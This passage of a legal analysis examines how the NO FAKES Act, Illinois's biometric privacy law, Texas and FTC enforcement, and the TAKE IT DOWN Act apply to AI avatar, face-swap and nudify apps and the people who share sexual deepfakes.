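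The bill's test for tools is close to Tennessee's. It covers a product that is designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", is promoted for that purpose, or has little other commercial use. Under a safe harbour, the makers of all other tools are not liable for the replicas their customers share. This contradicts the Cato Institute's general claim that building a tool merely capable of making a replica would become illegal. Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes the bill, imagines people shutting down an app that animates old photographs. The safe harbour would probably also protect many nudify apps, for the same reason that the ELVIS Act fits them badly.

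### Signing a likeness away

People could license the federal right while alive but could not sell it outright. A licence for an adult could last at most ten years and would have to be in writing, signed, and reasonably specific about the intended uses. For a child, the licence would end after five years or at age eighteen, whichever came first, and a court would have to approve it. Union agreements that deal with digital replicas would be exempt from these rules.

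The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, joined a coalition letter warning that a background actor who signs a release, or someone who clicks through an app's terms, could give away the rights to their face for years. The bill's ten-year limit on licences and its requirement that they specify uses reduce that risk but don't remove it. American law generally accepts electronic signatures, and the bill does not require a handwritten one for a licence. An avatar app could therefore try to put a specific enough clause in its terms of service, and a court would have to decide whether the user had signed it. Replicas made under a licence could also stay in use after it expired, subject to its terms.

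### Notice, removal and damages

Sites that mainly host what their users upload would have to register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. Search engines, app stores and web hosts could register if they wanted the same protection. The depicted person would send a signed notice, which could be electronic, identifying herself and the material and stating her good-faith belief that she did not authorise the replica and that no exception applies. The site would then have to take the material down "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". By contrast, federal law on intimate images sets a limit of 48 hours.

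Once a site has processed a notice, it must also remove later uploads of the same file. The site finds them with a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file that is effectively unique to it.

The uploader can send a counter-notice. The site may then restore the material, but it must wait at least 14 days, and the material stays down if the depicted person sues.

If a man posts one fake video of a woman on a public video site and she sends the site a proper notice, the minimum award depends on who the defendant is and how they behaved.

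| Defendant | Minimum award for the one video |
|---|---|
| The man who posted it | $5,000 |
| A company, not an online service, that knowingly reposted it | $25,000 |
| A site that took it down promptly after the notice | Nothing |
| A site with a proper removal system that failed to take it down | $25,000 |
| A site that made no good-faith effort to comply, after 60 displays | $300,000 |
| The same site, after 150 displays or more | $750,000 |

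The last two rows are based on damages of $5,000 for each unauthorised display, copy or transmission, capped at $750,000 per work. If a court treats each viewing as a display, 150 viewings would reach the cap. A woman who could prove greater losses would recover those instead, plus any profits from the use not already counted in those losses. A court could also award punitive damages for malicious or knowing violations. Labelling the video as AI-generated would not be a defence.

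### How the bill stalled

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the vote as unanimous, as does the office of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's main sponsors, in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026). However, a voice vote does not record individual positions, and Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that Democrat Alex Padilla and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about free speech.

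On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting, Cruz objected "at least as of now" but offered to work with Blackburn. He asked whether the AI videos that President Trump shares, or satire from sites like The Onion, might break the law. Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who introduced it, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

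After an objection of this kind, the Senate can still debate the bill and vote on it in the ordinary way, but that takes floor time. A bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again.

### Whether it would help ordinary people

Supporters of the bill argue that current state laws protect people unevenly, and that everyone should control their own face and voice. Actors and record companies lead the campaign. An open letter from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA has more than 16,000 signatures, according to Roll Call, and TikTok and YouTube also back the bill. RIAA, the American record industry's trade group, notes that the White House's framework for AI legislation recommends a federal right of this kind, with exceptions for satire and news. EFF's *NO FAKES Act* (2025) argues that existing law already deals with many harms from deceptive images, and that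 Congress should only fill gaps.

The bill would fill much of the gap for a private person. She would not have to show that her likeness has commercial value, and her minimum award against an individual would be $5,000 instead of California's $750. The defendant would pay her legal fees if she won. If she lost, she would owe the defendant's fees only if she had sued in bad faith, a much smaller risk than under California's loser-pays rule.

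The bill would also help her find out whom to sue. With a copy of her notice and a sworn declaration, she could get a court clerk to issue a subpoena ordering the site to identify the uploader. The Cato Institute objects that no judge weighs the claim first, so a politician could use the same process to unmask an anonymous critic. The bill's wording supports that objection, since the clerk checks only that the papers are in order.

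These advantages mostly depend on the image reaching a public site. In the group chat, she would be left arguing about what "public" means.

### Satire and removal on notice

The bill exempts replicas in news reports, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as uses that are "fleeting or negligible". These exemptions don't cover replicas that depict sexually explicit conduct. An ordinary Onion sketch about a senator would seem to be exempt, which weakens Cruz's example.

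However, commentary and satire must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", conditions the First Amendment does not impose. The Cato Institute cites Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, who said at the committee's session that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Becca Balint, a member of Congress from his state, because the advertisement "was not satire". It could still have counted as criticism, which the bill also exempts. If a co-sponsor reads the exceptions that narrowly, the targets of political speech will too.

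The larger danger to satire comes from the platforms, which have to decide what counts as satire before any court does. A site owes nothing if it removes a clip after a notice. If it keeps the clip up because it looks like satire, it owes at least $25,000 if it is wrong and gains almost nothing if it is right. The bill limits a site's liability to actual damages when it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica, but this doesn't help with satire, because a satirical deepfake is still a replica, although an exempt one. EFF is therefore right that platforms get no protection for an honest judgment about satire. Its warning of penalties "up to $750,000 per work" for guessing wrong is less fair, since that figure applies to sites that have made no good-faith effort to run the removal system.

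Some older complaints about the bill no longer apply. A July 2025 coalition letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) objected that people sending notices had to consider only whether an image was a replica, not whether it was satire. The 2026 text requires senders to state that no exception applies, and those who haven't considered this in good faith can owe $25,000 per notice. Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) criticized the bill for lacking a counter-notice process, which it now has.

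A counter-notice is harder to file than a takedown notice. The depicted person can sign electronically, while the uploader must sign by hand in front of a notary, give an address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Even then, the site may leave the clip down. Few people would do all that for a joke video. Roll Call quotes NetChoice, a technology industry group, calling the procedure "unworkable", which seems about right for casual users.

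No one knows how many wrongful notices to expect. The Cato Institute cites studies of copyright removal, the closest existing system, with estimates of the share of false or improper notices ranging from 5% to 70%.

### What platforms would have to pay for

Critics also say the bill would force platforms to police everything their users post, but the actual duty is much narrower. According to the Cato Institute, a site that gets a notice would have to use broad filters to remove all present and future content containing the replica. But the bill disclaims any general duty to monitor, and a site must look only for later uploads that match the fingerprint of the file in the notice. A different fake of the same person would need a new notice, and an edited copy of the old one might too. This limits both the cost to sites and the protection for victims. Sites would still have to compare new uploads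 with a growing list of fingerprints. Large platforms already do this for other material, but small ones may find it expensive.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, another industry group, has calculated that a service could owe more than $1 billion for about 1,300 uploads. That is roughly right if the service made no good-faith effort to comply and owed the maximum of $750,000 for every work, which comes to $975 million. A service with a proper system that wrongly left up the same 1,300 works would owe $32.5 million in minimum awards, and one that removed them all on notice would owe nothing. The $1 billion figure is a fair warning to services that ignore notices, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of running a compliance system.

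The bill's text supports NetChoice's other complaint well, that it fails to create one national standard. Blackburn has said that "America needs one set of rules for AI", but the bill would override only state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, and it would leave in place any claims that existed on 2 January 2025, one day after the Illinois and California laws took effect. It would also leave in place state laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas, whenever they were passed. The ELVIS Act and Kyland Young's claim under section 3344 would both survive. An app maker would have to comply with the federal law and most existing state laws, while an injured person could choose whichever law suited her case.

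## Suing an app under biometric privacy law

The NO FAKES Act would apply only after somebody had shared a replica. BIPA, the Illinois biometric statute, applies earlier, when a company measures a face, regardless of what image the app then generates or whether it generates one at all. The man who uploaded fifteen selfies to an avatar app is therefore a natural plaintiff under BIPA, even though he has no complaint about his portraits. If he lives in Illinois and the app scanned his face without properly asking him, the company may owe him $1,000 or more.

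### What counts as a scan of a face

BIPA protects "biometric identifiers", which the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or "face geometry". The definition excludes photographs, so the statute doesn't cover a company that only stores selfies.

Companies have argued that BIPA's exclusion for photographs also covers measurements taken from them. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Chicago rejected that argument in a case about Google Photos, which made templates of the faces in uploaded pictures. The judge reasoned that the statute covers scans of face geometry and does not require them to be made in person. Most courts have agreed, and under the companies' reading BIPA would hardly apply to photo apps.

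Whether an app scans a face is clearer for some kinds of app than for others. Face-swap software plainly does, since it maps facial features. Avatar apps that summarise a single photograph as a string of numbers usually get those numbers from face-recognition software, which is built to tell people apart. An avatar app that trains a copy of its model on a user's selfies is a harder case, because the likeness is spread across the model's parameters and the app may never produce a separate set of measurements. A nudify app can keep the original face and generate only the body, so it may not measure the face at all.

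*Flora v. Prisma Labs, Inc* (2023), Loevy & Loevy's complaint over the avatar app Lensa, broadly defines a "scan" as any systematic examination and "geometry" as the relative arrangement of parts, so neither requires measuring a distance or an angle. On that reading, almost any software that learns a face makes a scan. The case never got far enough for a judge to rule on these definitions.

### The five duties

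Lensa, an app made by the California company Prisma Labs, became very popular in late 2022 when it added "magic avatars", which it generated from eight to twenty photographs uploaded by the user. The complaint against Prisma Labs cites estimates that more than four million people downloaded the app in the first five days of December. It alleges that the company violated all five duties in section 15 of BIPA, which Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs* (2025) sets out one by one.

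| Section | What the company must do | What Lensa's users alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a) | Publish a schedule for destroying face data once it has served its purpose, and within three years of the person's last contact at the latest | The policy covered the deletion of photographs but not of face data |
| 15(b) | Before collecting, tell the person in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and get a written release | The policy never used the words "biometric" or "facial geometry" |
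| 15(c) | Not sell or otherwise profit from face data | Prisma used the data to improve Lensa |
| 15(d) | Not disclose face data without consent | Prisma sent it to outside cloud servers |
| 15(e) | Protect it with the care usual in the industry | Prisma's storage fell short |

According to Prisma's privacy policy, the company saw only anonymised information about a face's position, orientation and "topology". The complaint argues that Prisma could not have returned a recognisable portrait if its data were anonymous. But a recognisable portrait shows only that Prisma handled recognisable photographs, which BIPA excludes, not that it extracted face measurements from them.

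The complaint is stronger on what Prisma told people. Prisma's policy of 2 December 2022 said that the company used customers' photos and videos to train its algorithms, but the 15 December version dropped that statement. Neither version informed users in writing that the company was collecting scans of their faces, for what purpose or for how long.

Tapping "accept" on vague terms does not amount to the consent BIPA requires. BIPA has expressly allowed electronic signatures since August 2024, so a single clear screen before the first upload could satisfy section 15(b) for the user's own face. That screen could not cover other people's faces, because the release has to come from the person whose face the app scans. According to the complaint, nothing stopped a Lensa user from uploading pictures of a former partner or a school rival.

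### What a claim is worth

A plaintiff in Illinois does not have to show that the scan caused harm. The state's Supreme Court decided this in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), in which a mother sued because an amusement park had taken her fourteen-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. She alleged no identity theft or other loss. The court held that a violation of the statute was enough to make the boy "aggrieved", the word BIPA uses for people who may sue.

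The statutory award is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the plaintiff's actual losses if they are greater. The court can also award legal fees. The number of violations matters more than either amount. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a restaurant manager sued over having to scan her finger to use the company's computers, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court suggested that the legislature review damages, and the legislature amended the statute in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now owes that person "at most, one recovery" under section 15(b).

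For a user who uploads eight selfies to an avatar app that scans each one without a release, the change looks like this:

| | One violation per scan | One violation per person |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 8 × $1,000 = $8,000 | $1,000 |
| Intentional or reckless | 8 × $5,000 = $40,000 | $5,000 |

If 10,000 Illinois users did the same, the company's exposure for negligence would fall from $80 million to $10 million.

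Under the new limit, a user may still be able to recover more than once. The limit applies separately to each method of collection, so if the app also measured the user's face through the phone's depth-sensing camera, he could argue for a second $1,000. The amendment separately limits recoveries for disclosure under section 15(d) to one for each recipient. Prisma's policy named two cloud providers, Google and Amazon. If a court treated sending face data to a cloud provider as disclosure, the same user could claim $1,000 for the collection and $1,000 for each provider, or $3,000 in all.

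Courts disagree about whether the limit applies to older cases, which the amendment doesn't address. Under Illinois law, a change that affects only remedies applies to pending cases, while a change to people's rights and duties applies only to the future. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, decided that the amendment changed only remedies. It noted that the legislature had amended the section on damages but not section 15, which contains the duties. The plaintiffs argued that the new text, under which a company "has committed a single violation", turns thousands of violations into one and so changes the wrong itself. The judges answered that *Cothron* had decided when claims arise for the purpose of time limits, and had not interpreted "violation" in the damages section.

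Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, which would come to $7.5 million at $5,000 a scan. After the ruling, he could recover at most $5,000 for the collection.

The plaintiffs' argument is reasonable, and other courts had already accepted it. Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* reports that at least three federal trial courts and several state courts had refused to apply the limit to older cases. *Clay* settles the matter for federal courts in Illinois but does not bind state judges. No Illinois appellate court had taken up the question when the law firm Thompson Coburn wrote *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Illinois allows five years to sue under BIPA, so somebody who uploaded selfies in December 2022 has until December 2027, and a state court may be the better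 place to seek $8,000. Cybersecurity Law Report's *BIPA Litigation Dynamics Following Seventh Circuit Clay Decision* also expects the ruling to influence where plaintiffs sue.

The Seventh Circuit read the statute as letting judges decide whether to award damages at all, so even $1,000 is not guaranteed. This discretion matters most in class actions, where damages might otherwise bankrupt a company. Even with a limit of one recovery per person, the total can be very large when a product has millions of users. In June 2026 a federal judge in southern Illinois allowed a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app to advance (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). The Seventh Circuit then declined to hear Apple's appeal against letting the case proceed as a class action. Jamie Young (2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*)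 puts the amount at stake at up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 each for 6.5 million people.

### Users and the arbitration clause

Five Illinois residents, one of them a child, filed a class action against Prisma Labs, the company behind Lensa, in February 2023 in California, where it has its headquarters. They had all accepted Lensa's terms of use, which sent disputes to private arbitration and banned class actions. Judge Charles Breyer of the Northern District of California enforced the clause and paused the lawsuit in *Flora v. Prisma Labs, Inc.* (2023).

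The users argued that the clause was unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce, because nobody can negotiate an app's terms. Judge Breyer answered that they could have opted out by writing to Prisma within 30 days. He reasoned that an employee might be afraid to annoy a new employer by opting out, but a customer of a photo editor would not. He also found that the clause was clearly labelled, in bold type, in a short document.

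The reasoning is sound as contract law, but it assumes that customers will read the terms of a cartoon-portrait app and then post a letter. The users' only other argument was that the clause conflicted with the rules of JAMS, the private arbitration company it named. Unfortunately, they did not argue the child's position separately, though American law usually lets minors back out of contracts.

The plaintiffs' JAMS argument succeeded only on the location of hearings. Lensa's terms required hearings in Santa Clara County, California, but JAMS's standards entitle consumers to a hearing near home, so Judge Breyer struck out the location and kept the rest. A user who starts an arbitration pays a $250 filing fee, and Prisma pays the remaining costs.

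A single user therefore spends $250 to pursue perhaps $1,000 and has no class to share a lawyer with, so few people will bother. The clause carries some risk for the company too, since it must pay its share of the fees in every case and a law firm that signs up thousands of users can file thousands of claims at once. Lensa's terms made arbitration confidential, so the public may never learn whether any of the five won.

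### People who never used the app

An arbitration clause is not usually an obstacle for the woman whose classmate uploaded her photograph, and BIPA also seems to suit her because it doesn't protect only customers. It covers "a person's or a customer's" data, and the Ninth Circuit read those words literally in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's software had processed his face to see whether it could suggest a name. The trial judge thought it absurd to require Facebook to get consent from strangers, but the appeals court said the statute required it.

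Zellmer lost anyway, because the court held that an "identifier" has to be capable of identifying somebody, and that on the evidence Facebook's face signatures could not identify a non-user like him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature made a face signature by finding a face in a photograph, cropping and straightening it, and turning it into a string of numbers. It then compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends, and deleted it whether or not there was a match. Facebook made templates only for its own users.

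Zellmer offered evidence that the signature could predict age and gender. The court replied that knowing a person's gender rules out only about half the population, and noted that Facebook's software had once matched Zellmer to a woman. A company can therefore win if it shows that its data cannot identify the plaintiff, even if the data came from a scan of the plaintiff's face.

A good objection to this reasoning is that the same kind of number string did identify people whenever Facebook had a template to compare it with, which was the purpose of the feature. Zellmer was unidentifiable because Facebook had no template for him, and anyone with a labelled photograph of him and the same software could presumably have made one. The court relied on a Facebook manager's sworn statement that non-users' faces were anonymous to the company, and Zellmer had too little evidence to dispute it. A plaintiff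 with an expert witness might do better. The post *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, also cautions that a federal court in California is not the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and that other courts may not follow it.

*Zellmer* nevertheless weakens the claims of depicted people. When a face-swap app's library includes a performer's clips, as Reface's allegedly included Kyland Young's, the software traces the performer's face in every frame. The app maker can answer that the software uses those points to place the new face, not to identify the original one. The maker of a nudify app that outlines a woman's head to fit a body beneath it could give the same answer. A depicted person has a much stronger claim against an app that copies her likeness by running her photograph through face-recognition software, because that software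 has to be able to tell her from other people.

In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), Mark Martell claimed that X had scanned his face geometry by running PhotoDNA on a photograph of him. PhotoDNA computes a code from each uploaded image so that X can spot known pictures of child sexual abuse. A federal judge in Chicago dismissed the claim because a code that identifies a picture need not measure any face in it. The dismissal also protects victims of sexual deepfakes, because platforms use similar codes to stop people re-uploading those images, and a ruling for Martell could have required written consent from everybody whose face appeared in an upload.

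Non-users have done better in lawsuits over products whose purpose was to recognise faces. Google agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million over Google Photos, in a settlement that covered Illinois residents who appeared in other people's pictures. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the web to build a face-search engine for the police. Its settlement, approved in 2025, gave a 23% stake in the company to a class of people, most of whom had never heard of it.

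### A face in the training data

Tyrone Brantley never used Lensa either, but he complained that pictures of him had helped to train it. Lensa's avatars came from Stable Diffusion, an image model made by another company, Stability AI. Stability AI had trained the model on LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion images and captions from the web. Brantley had posted photographs on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and two dating apps for years, and he called it "virtually certain" that some of them were in the list.

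Judge Jorge Alonso of the Northern District of Illinois dismissed *Brantley v. Prisma Labs, Inc.* on 6 August 2024, according to the legal blog Inside Class Actions. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete personal injury. An unlawful scan or disclosure of someone's face data counts as one by itself, since it resembles an invasion of privacy. Section 15(c), which bans profiting from face data, imposes a duty to the public at large, so a plaintiff suing under it in federal court must also show some personal loss. Brantley did not get that far, because he had not plausibly alleged that anybody had used his face. An article he relied on said the image list drew on only about a tenth of the images in a larger web archive.

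A plaintiff can sometimes proceed on a suspicion if only the defendant knows the truth. The judge did not let Brantley do so because LAION-5B is public and people can search it for their own pictures with free tools. Prisma said that a search for his name had found nothing. A search by name proves little, since most photographs online carry no name, but it was up to Brantley to find his picture. It would help anyone planning a similar suit to search the dataset first and keep a copy of any results.

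That part of the ruling may help people whose pictures went into a private dataset. In November 2026 Meta asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action by Facebook and Instagram users who say it used their facial data to train AI models. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, the company argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their specific photos. But only Meta knows what is in its training data, and Judge Alonso's rule lets plaintiffs rely more on suspicion in such a case. Meta also claims BIPA's exemption for financial institutions, saying it owns a financial-services subsidiary. If the court accepts this, a large technology company could avoid the statute by opening a payments business.

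### Which court can hear the case

Judge Alonso also dismissed Brantley's suit for lack of jurisdiction over Prisma. A court can hear a case against an out-of-state company only if the company aimed the relevant conduct at the court's state. Prisma advertised nationwide and had earned $40 million from Lensa, but Brantley identified no marketing aimed at Illinois, and his living there was not enough.

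The same rule also blocked claims by people who had used an app. Two Illinois residents sued Wemagine.AI, the Canadian maker of Voila AI Artist, which turns photographs of faces into cartoons. Law Street Media's *Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Canadian Wemagine.AI Rejected for Second Time* reports that a judge dismissed their claims for lack of jurisdiction, this time without leave to try again.

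A plaintiff can avoid a dispute over personal jurisdiction by suing where the company has its headquarters, as Lensa's users did. For many app makers that is California, where federal judges have to follow *Zellmer*. Illinois state courts do not apply the federal concrete-injury requirement, so they suit a claim under section 15(c), but they face the same constitutional limits on jurisdiction over companies based elsewhere. An Illinois resident whose photograph went through an app run from abroad may have a valid claim but no practical place to bring it.

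### The newest cases against image tools

In October 2026 an Illinois resident filed a proposed class action over Grok on behalf of users who upload photographs of their faces to get edited images, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) describes the allegation as collecting and keeping faceprints without written consent. The plaintiff will have to show that Grok extracts a faceprint. A general image editor can change a photograph without making a separate record of the face, and if Grok works that way, the law's exclusion for photographs may defeat the claim.

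Virtual try-on tools, which draw glasses or make-up on a customer's face, are technically close to face filters because both must find the face before drawing on it. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit against an eyewear company over its try-on tool. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports that the lower court had dismissed the suit too early, without enough evidence on whether BIPA's exemption for health-care data applied. Avatar and face-swap apps could hardly claim that exemption.

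### When governments bring the case

Texas has had a biometric law since 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has to inform people and get their consent before it captures a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose, but neither the notice nor the consent has to be in writing. The penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation. The attorney general is not bound by arbitration clauses in an app's terms and does not need to find a plaintiff whose face is in the data.

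Texas brought its first case under the law in 2022, against Meta, over the same tagging feature that had processed Zellmer's face. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion. Google settled in May 2025 for $1.375 billion, but that agreement also covered location tracking and private browsing, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was for faces and voices. Both companies paid the state, not the people whose faces they had scanned.

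Texas probably won't see a third such case over an avatar app. Since January 2026 the Texas law has exempted biometric data that companies use to develop or offer AI systems, unless the system's purpose is to identify a specific individual. An avatar app draws faces without trying to recognise them, so it seems to fall within the exemption.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has no biometric statute to enforce, but it can act against companies that deceive their customers. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. The company also used their photos to develop face-recognition software that it sold to other businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their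 accounts.

The settlement, which the FTC announced in January 2021, included no fine but required Everalbum to delete the retained photographs, the face data it had derived without consent, and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Losing the models was the heavier penalty because the company was selling them. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built from images its face-recognition system had collected in its stores.

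Following BIPA's deletion schedule may not remove a person's face data from a model trained on their photos. Prisma's policy promised to delete users' photos once their avatars were ready. Knowing Machines doubts that this removes the face data, because researchers are still working out how much models memorise of their training images. If an avatar app trains a separate copy of the model for each user, it can erase that copy. If it also trains a shared model on everyone's selfies, the only sure way to remove one user is to retrain the model without their photos or delete it. BIPA lets judges issue injunctions, so a court could in principle order either, but that is a drastic remedy for one person with a $1,000 claim. A regulator acting for every user is better placed to ask for it.

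### What the law does not look at

BIPA's duties cover the measurement of a face but not the image an app generates. The Lensa complaint therefore bases none of its claims on the images it describes, which include avatars with sexualised bodies that users had not asked for. They also include nude images that a reporter received after uploading photographs from her childhood, although Lensa's terms banned nudity. Brantley listed deepfakes and the sexualisation of women and children among the harms in his complaint, but this did not prevent his case from failing.

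An app can therefore generate a nude image of its customer without breaking BIPA if it obtains a proper release, while an app that makes harmless cartoons owes the customer $1,000 if it doesn't. The woman whose classmate used a nudify app could sue under BIPA only if the software took an identifiable measurement of her face. Even then, she would be compensated for the measurement, not the nude image, and would receive the same amount as someone whose photograph was turned into a cartoon.

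The ordinary rules of European data-protection law cover any information about an identifiable person, including the uploaded photograph and a fake nude made from it. A company needs a lawful reason to process either. The law's special rules for biometric data are narrower than BIPA in one way, as they apply only when a company processes the data to identify someone uniquely.

In October 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the operator of Clothoff, a nudify app, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately under data-protection law. The operator is registered in the British Virgin Islands. In February 2026, Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images made with Grok, which could lead to a fine of up to 4% of the company's worldwide turnover. An Irish decision is more likely to be enforced, because X runs its European business from Dublin, while Clothoff's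 operator has little in Italy for the authority to seize.

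## Prosecuting or suing the person who makes or shares a sexual deepfake

Since 19 May 2025, when President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a person who makes a sexual deepfake with a nudify app may be committing a federal crime by sharing it. The Act bans publishing intimate images of real people without their consent, whether the images are authentic or made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images on request, a duty that took effect in May 2026.

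### What a prosecutor has to prove

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls a sexual deepfake a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone created or altered by technical means and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The Act defines "intimate" as roughly showing bare genitals, a bare female nipple or a sexual act. A picture that puts a woman in a bikini, as many Grok users requested, falls outside the Act even if she finds it humiliating.

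The realism test could also make these cases harder to win. Nudify apps often get small details of the body wrong, and a defendant could argue that nobody would mistake the picture for a photograph. He could make a similar argument if the picture had a visible "fake" label.

If the depicted person is an adult, the prosecutor has to show that the defendant knowingly published the image online without her consent. The image must not show a matter of public concern, or something she voluntarily exposed "in a public or commercial setting". The defendant must also have intended harm, or the image must have caused it, and psychological, financial and reputational harm all count. A man who shared the picture for fun, as many do, can therefore still be guilty if it harmed her.

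The test is different when the depicted person is under 18. Consent is irrelevant, but the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone sexually. Harm alone is not enough. A boy who says he was joking therefore has a better argument if the girl is 15 than if she is 18, although a jury would probably infer an intent to humiliate from a fake nude sent round her school.

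Agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication. The Act exempts good-faith reports to the police and disclosures meant to help the depicted person, such as a friend showing her the picture.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the depicted person is an adult and three if she is a minor. Threatening to publish a sexual deepfake in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress carries up to 18 months for an adult and 30 months for a minor. A court must also order restitution and make a convicted publisher forfeit any proceeds and the equipment he used. The Act leaves images that count as child pornography to older laws with much heavier sentences, so its three-year offence mainly covers fake nude images of minors that those laws don't cover.

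The offence barely protects the performer whose body appears in a face swap. If the clip comes from commercial pornography, she exposed her body voluntarily in a commercial setting.

### Making an image without sharing it

The Act punishes publishing and threatening to publish, so a classmate who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeps it on his phone does not break it. The Act does not define "publish", so it is unclear whether sharing a deepfake in a small group chat counts, as it is under the NO FAKES Act.

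In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult who does not consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that the adult does. Asking someone else to create one is a separate offence. Parliament passed the law in June 2025, but the offences took effect only in February 2026, after the scandal over Grok. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the creator shared the image or wanted to hurt anyone. The English definition of an intimate image is also wider, since it can include a person in underwear. Making an indecent fake photograph of someone under 18 was already a crime.

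The argument for criminalising creation is that the violation begins when someone makes the picture, and that once he shares it, police are too late to prevent much of the harm. But the offence is hard to detect, because if he never shows anyone the picture, the person depicted won't know to report it. Police will mostly find such images while searching a phone for some other reason.

A US ban on privately creating sexual deepfakes would also raise a constitutional question. In August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they show no real child, according to Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing them. The ruling does not protect sexual deepfakes, because they show real people, but anyone defending a ban would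 have to explain why that difference justifies applying it inside the home.

### The first prosecutions

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He harassed at least six women with real and generated nude images between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. He sent some of the fakes to a victim's co-workers and threatened to circulate others unless the women's mothers sent him nude photographs of themselves.

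On 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. Little of that can be for the new crime, which carries at most two years when the depicted person is an adult. The rest was for cyberstalking and the child abuse images.

His case also shows how long it can take to stop a persistent offender. Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that one victim went to her local police after almost two weeks of messages, and officers questioned Strahler two days later. He admitted sending the messages. The police charged him with minor offences, a court ordered him to stay away from her, and he went free. By April her co-workers were receiving the images. The FBI took over and arrested him only in June, after more women had come forward. Cole notes that Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes. The federal Act did not exist until the last weeks of his harassment.

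Beck adds that the woman could see something was wrong with the generated videos, which looked glossy and showed a body unlike hers. Because Strahler pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether the videos were realistic enough to be digital forgeries.

On 20 May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced charges against two more men, in cases closer to large-scale publishing than to stalking. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the office alleges that Cornelius Shannon, 51, posted at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, which drew millions of views. Arturo Hernandez, 20, allegedly posted about 113 albums depicting some 50 women, including people who were not public figures. Beck reports that one album started from graduation pictures in a high school yearbook. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

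Beck counted these three defendants in July 2026, 14 months after the Act became law. All of them allegedly had many victims, and Strahler continued after the police warned him. Focusing on such cases is a sensible use of prosecutors' limited time, but it does little for a woman when a single fake picture of her is shared in one group chat.

### Suing for damages

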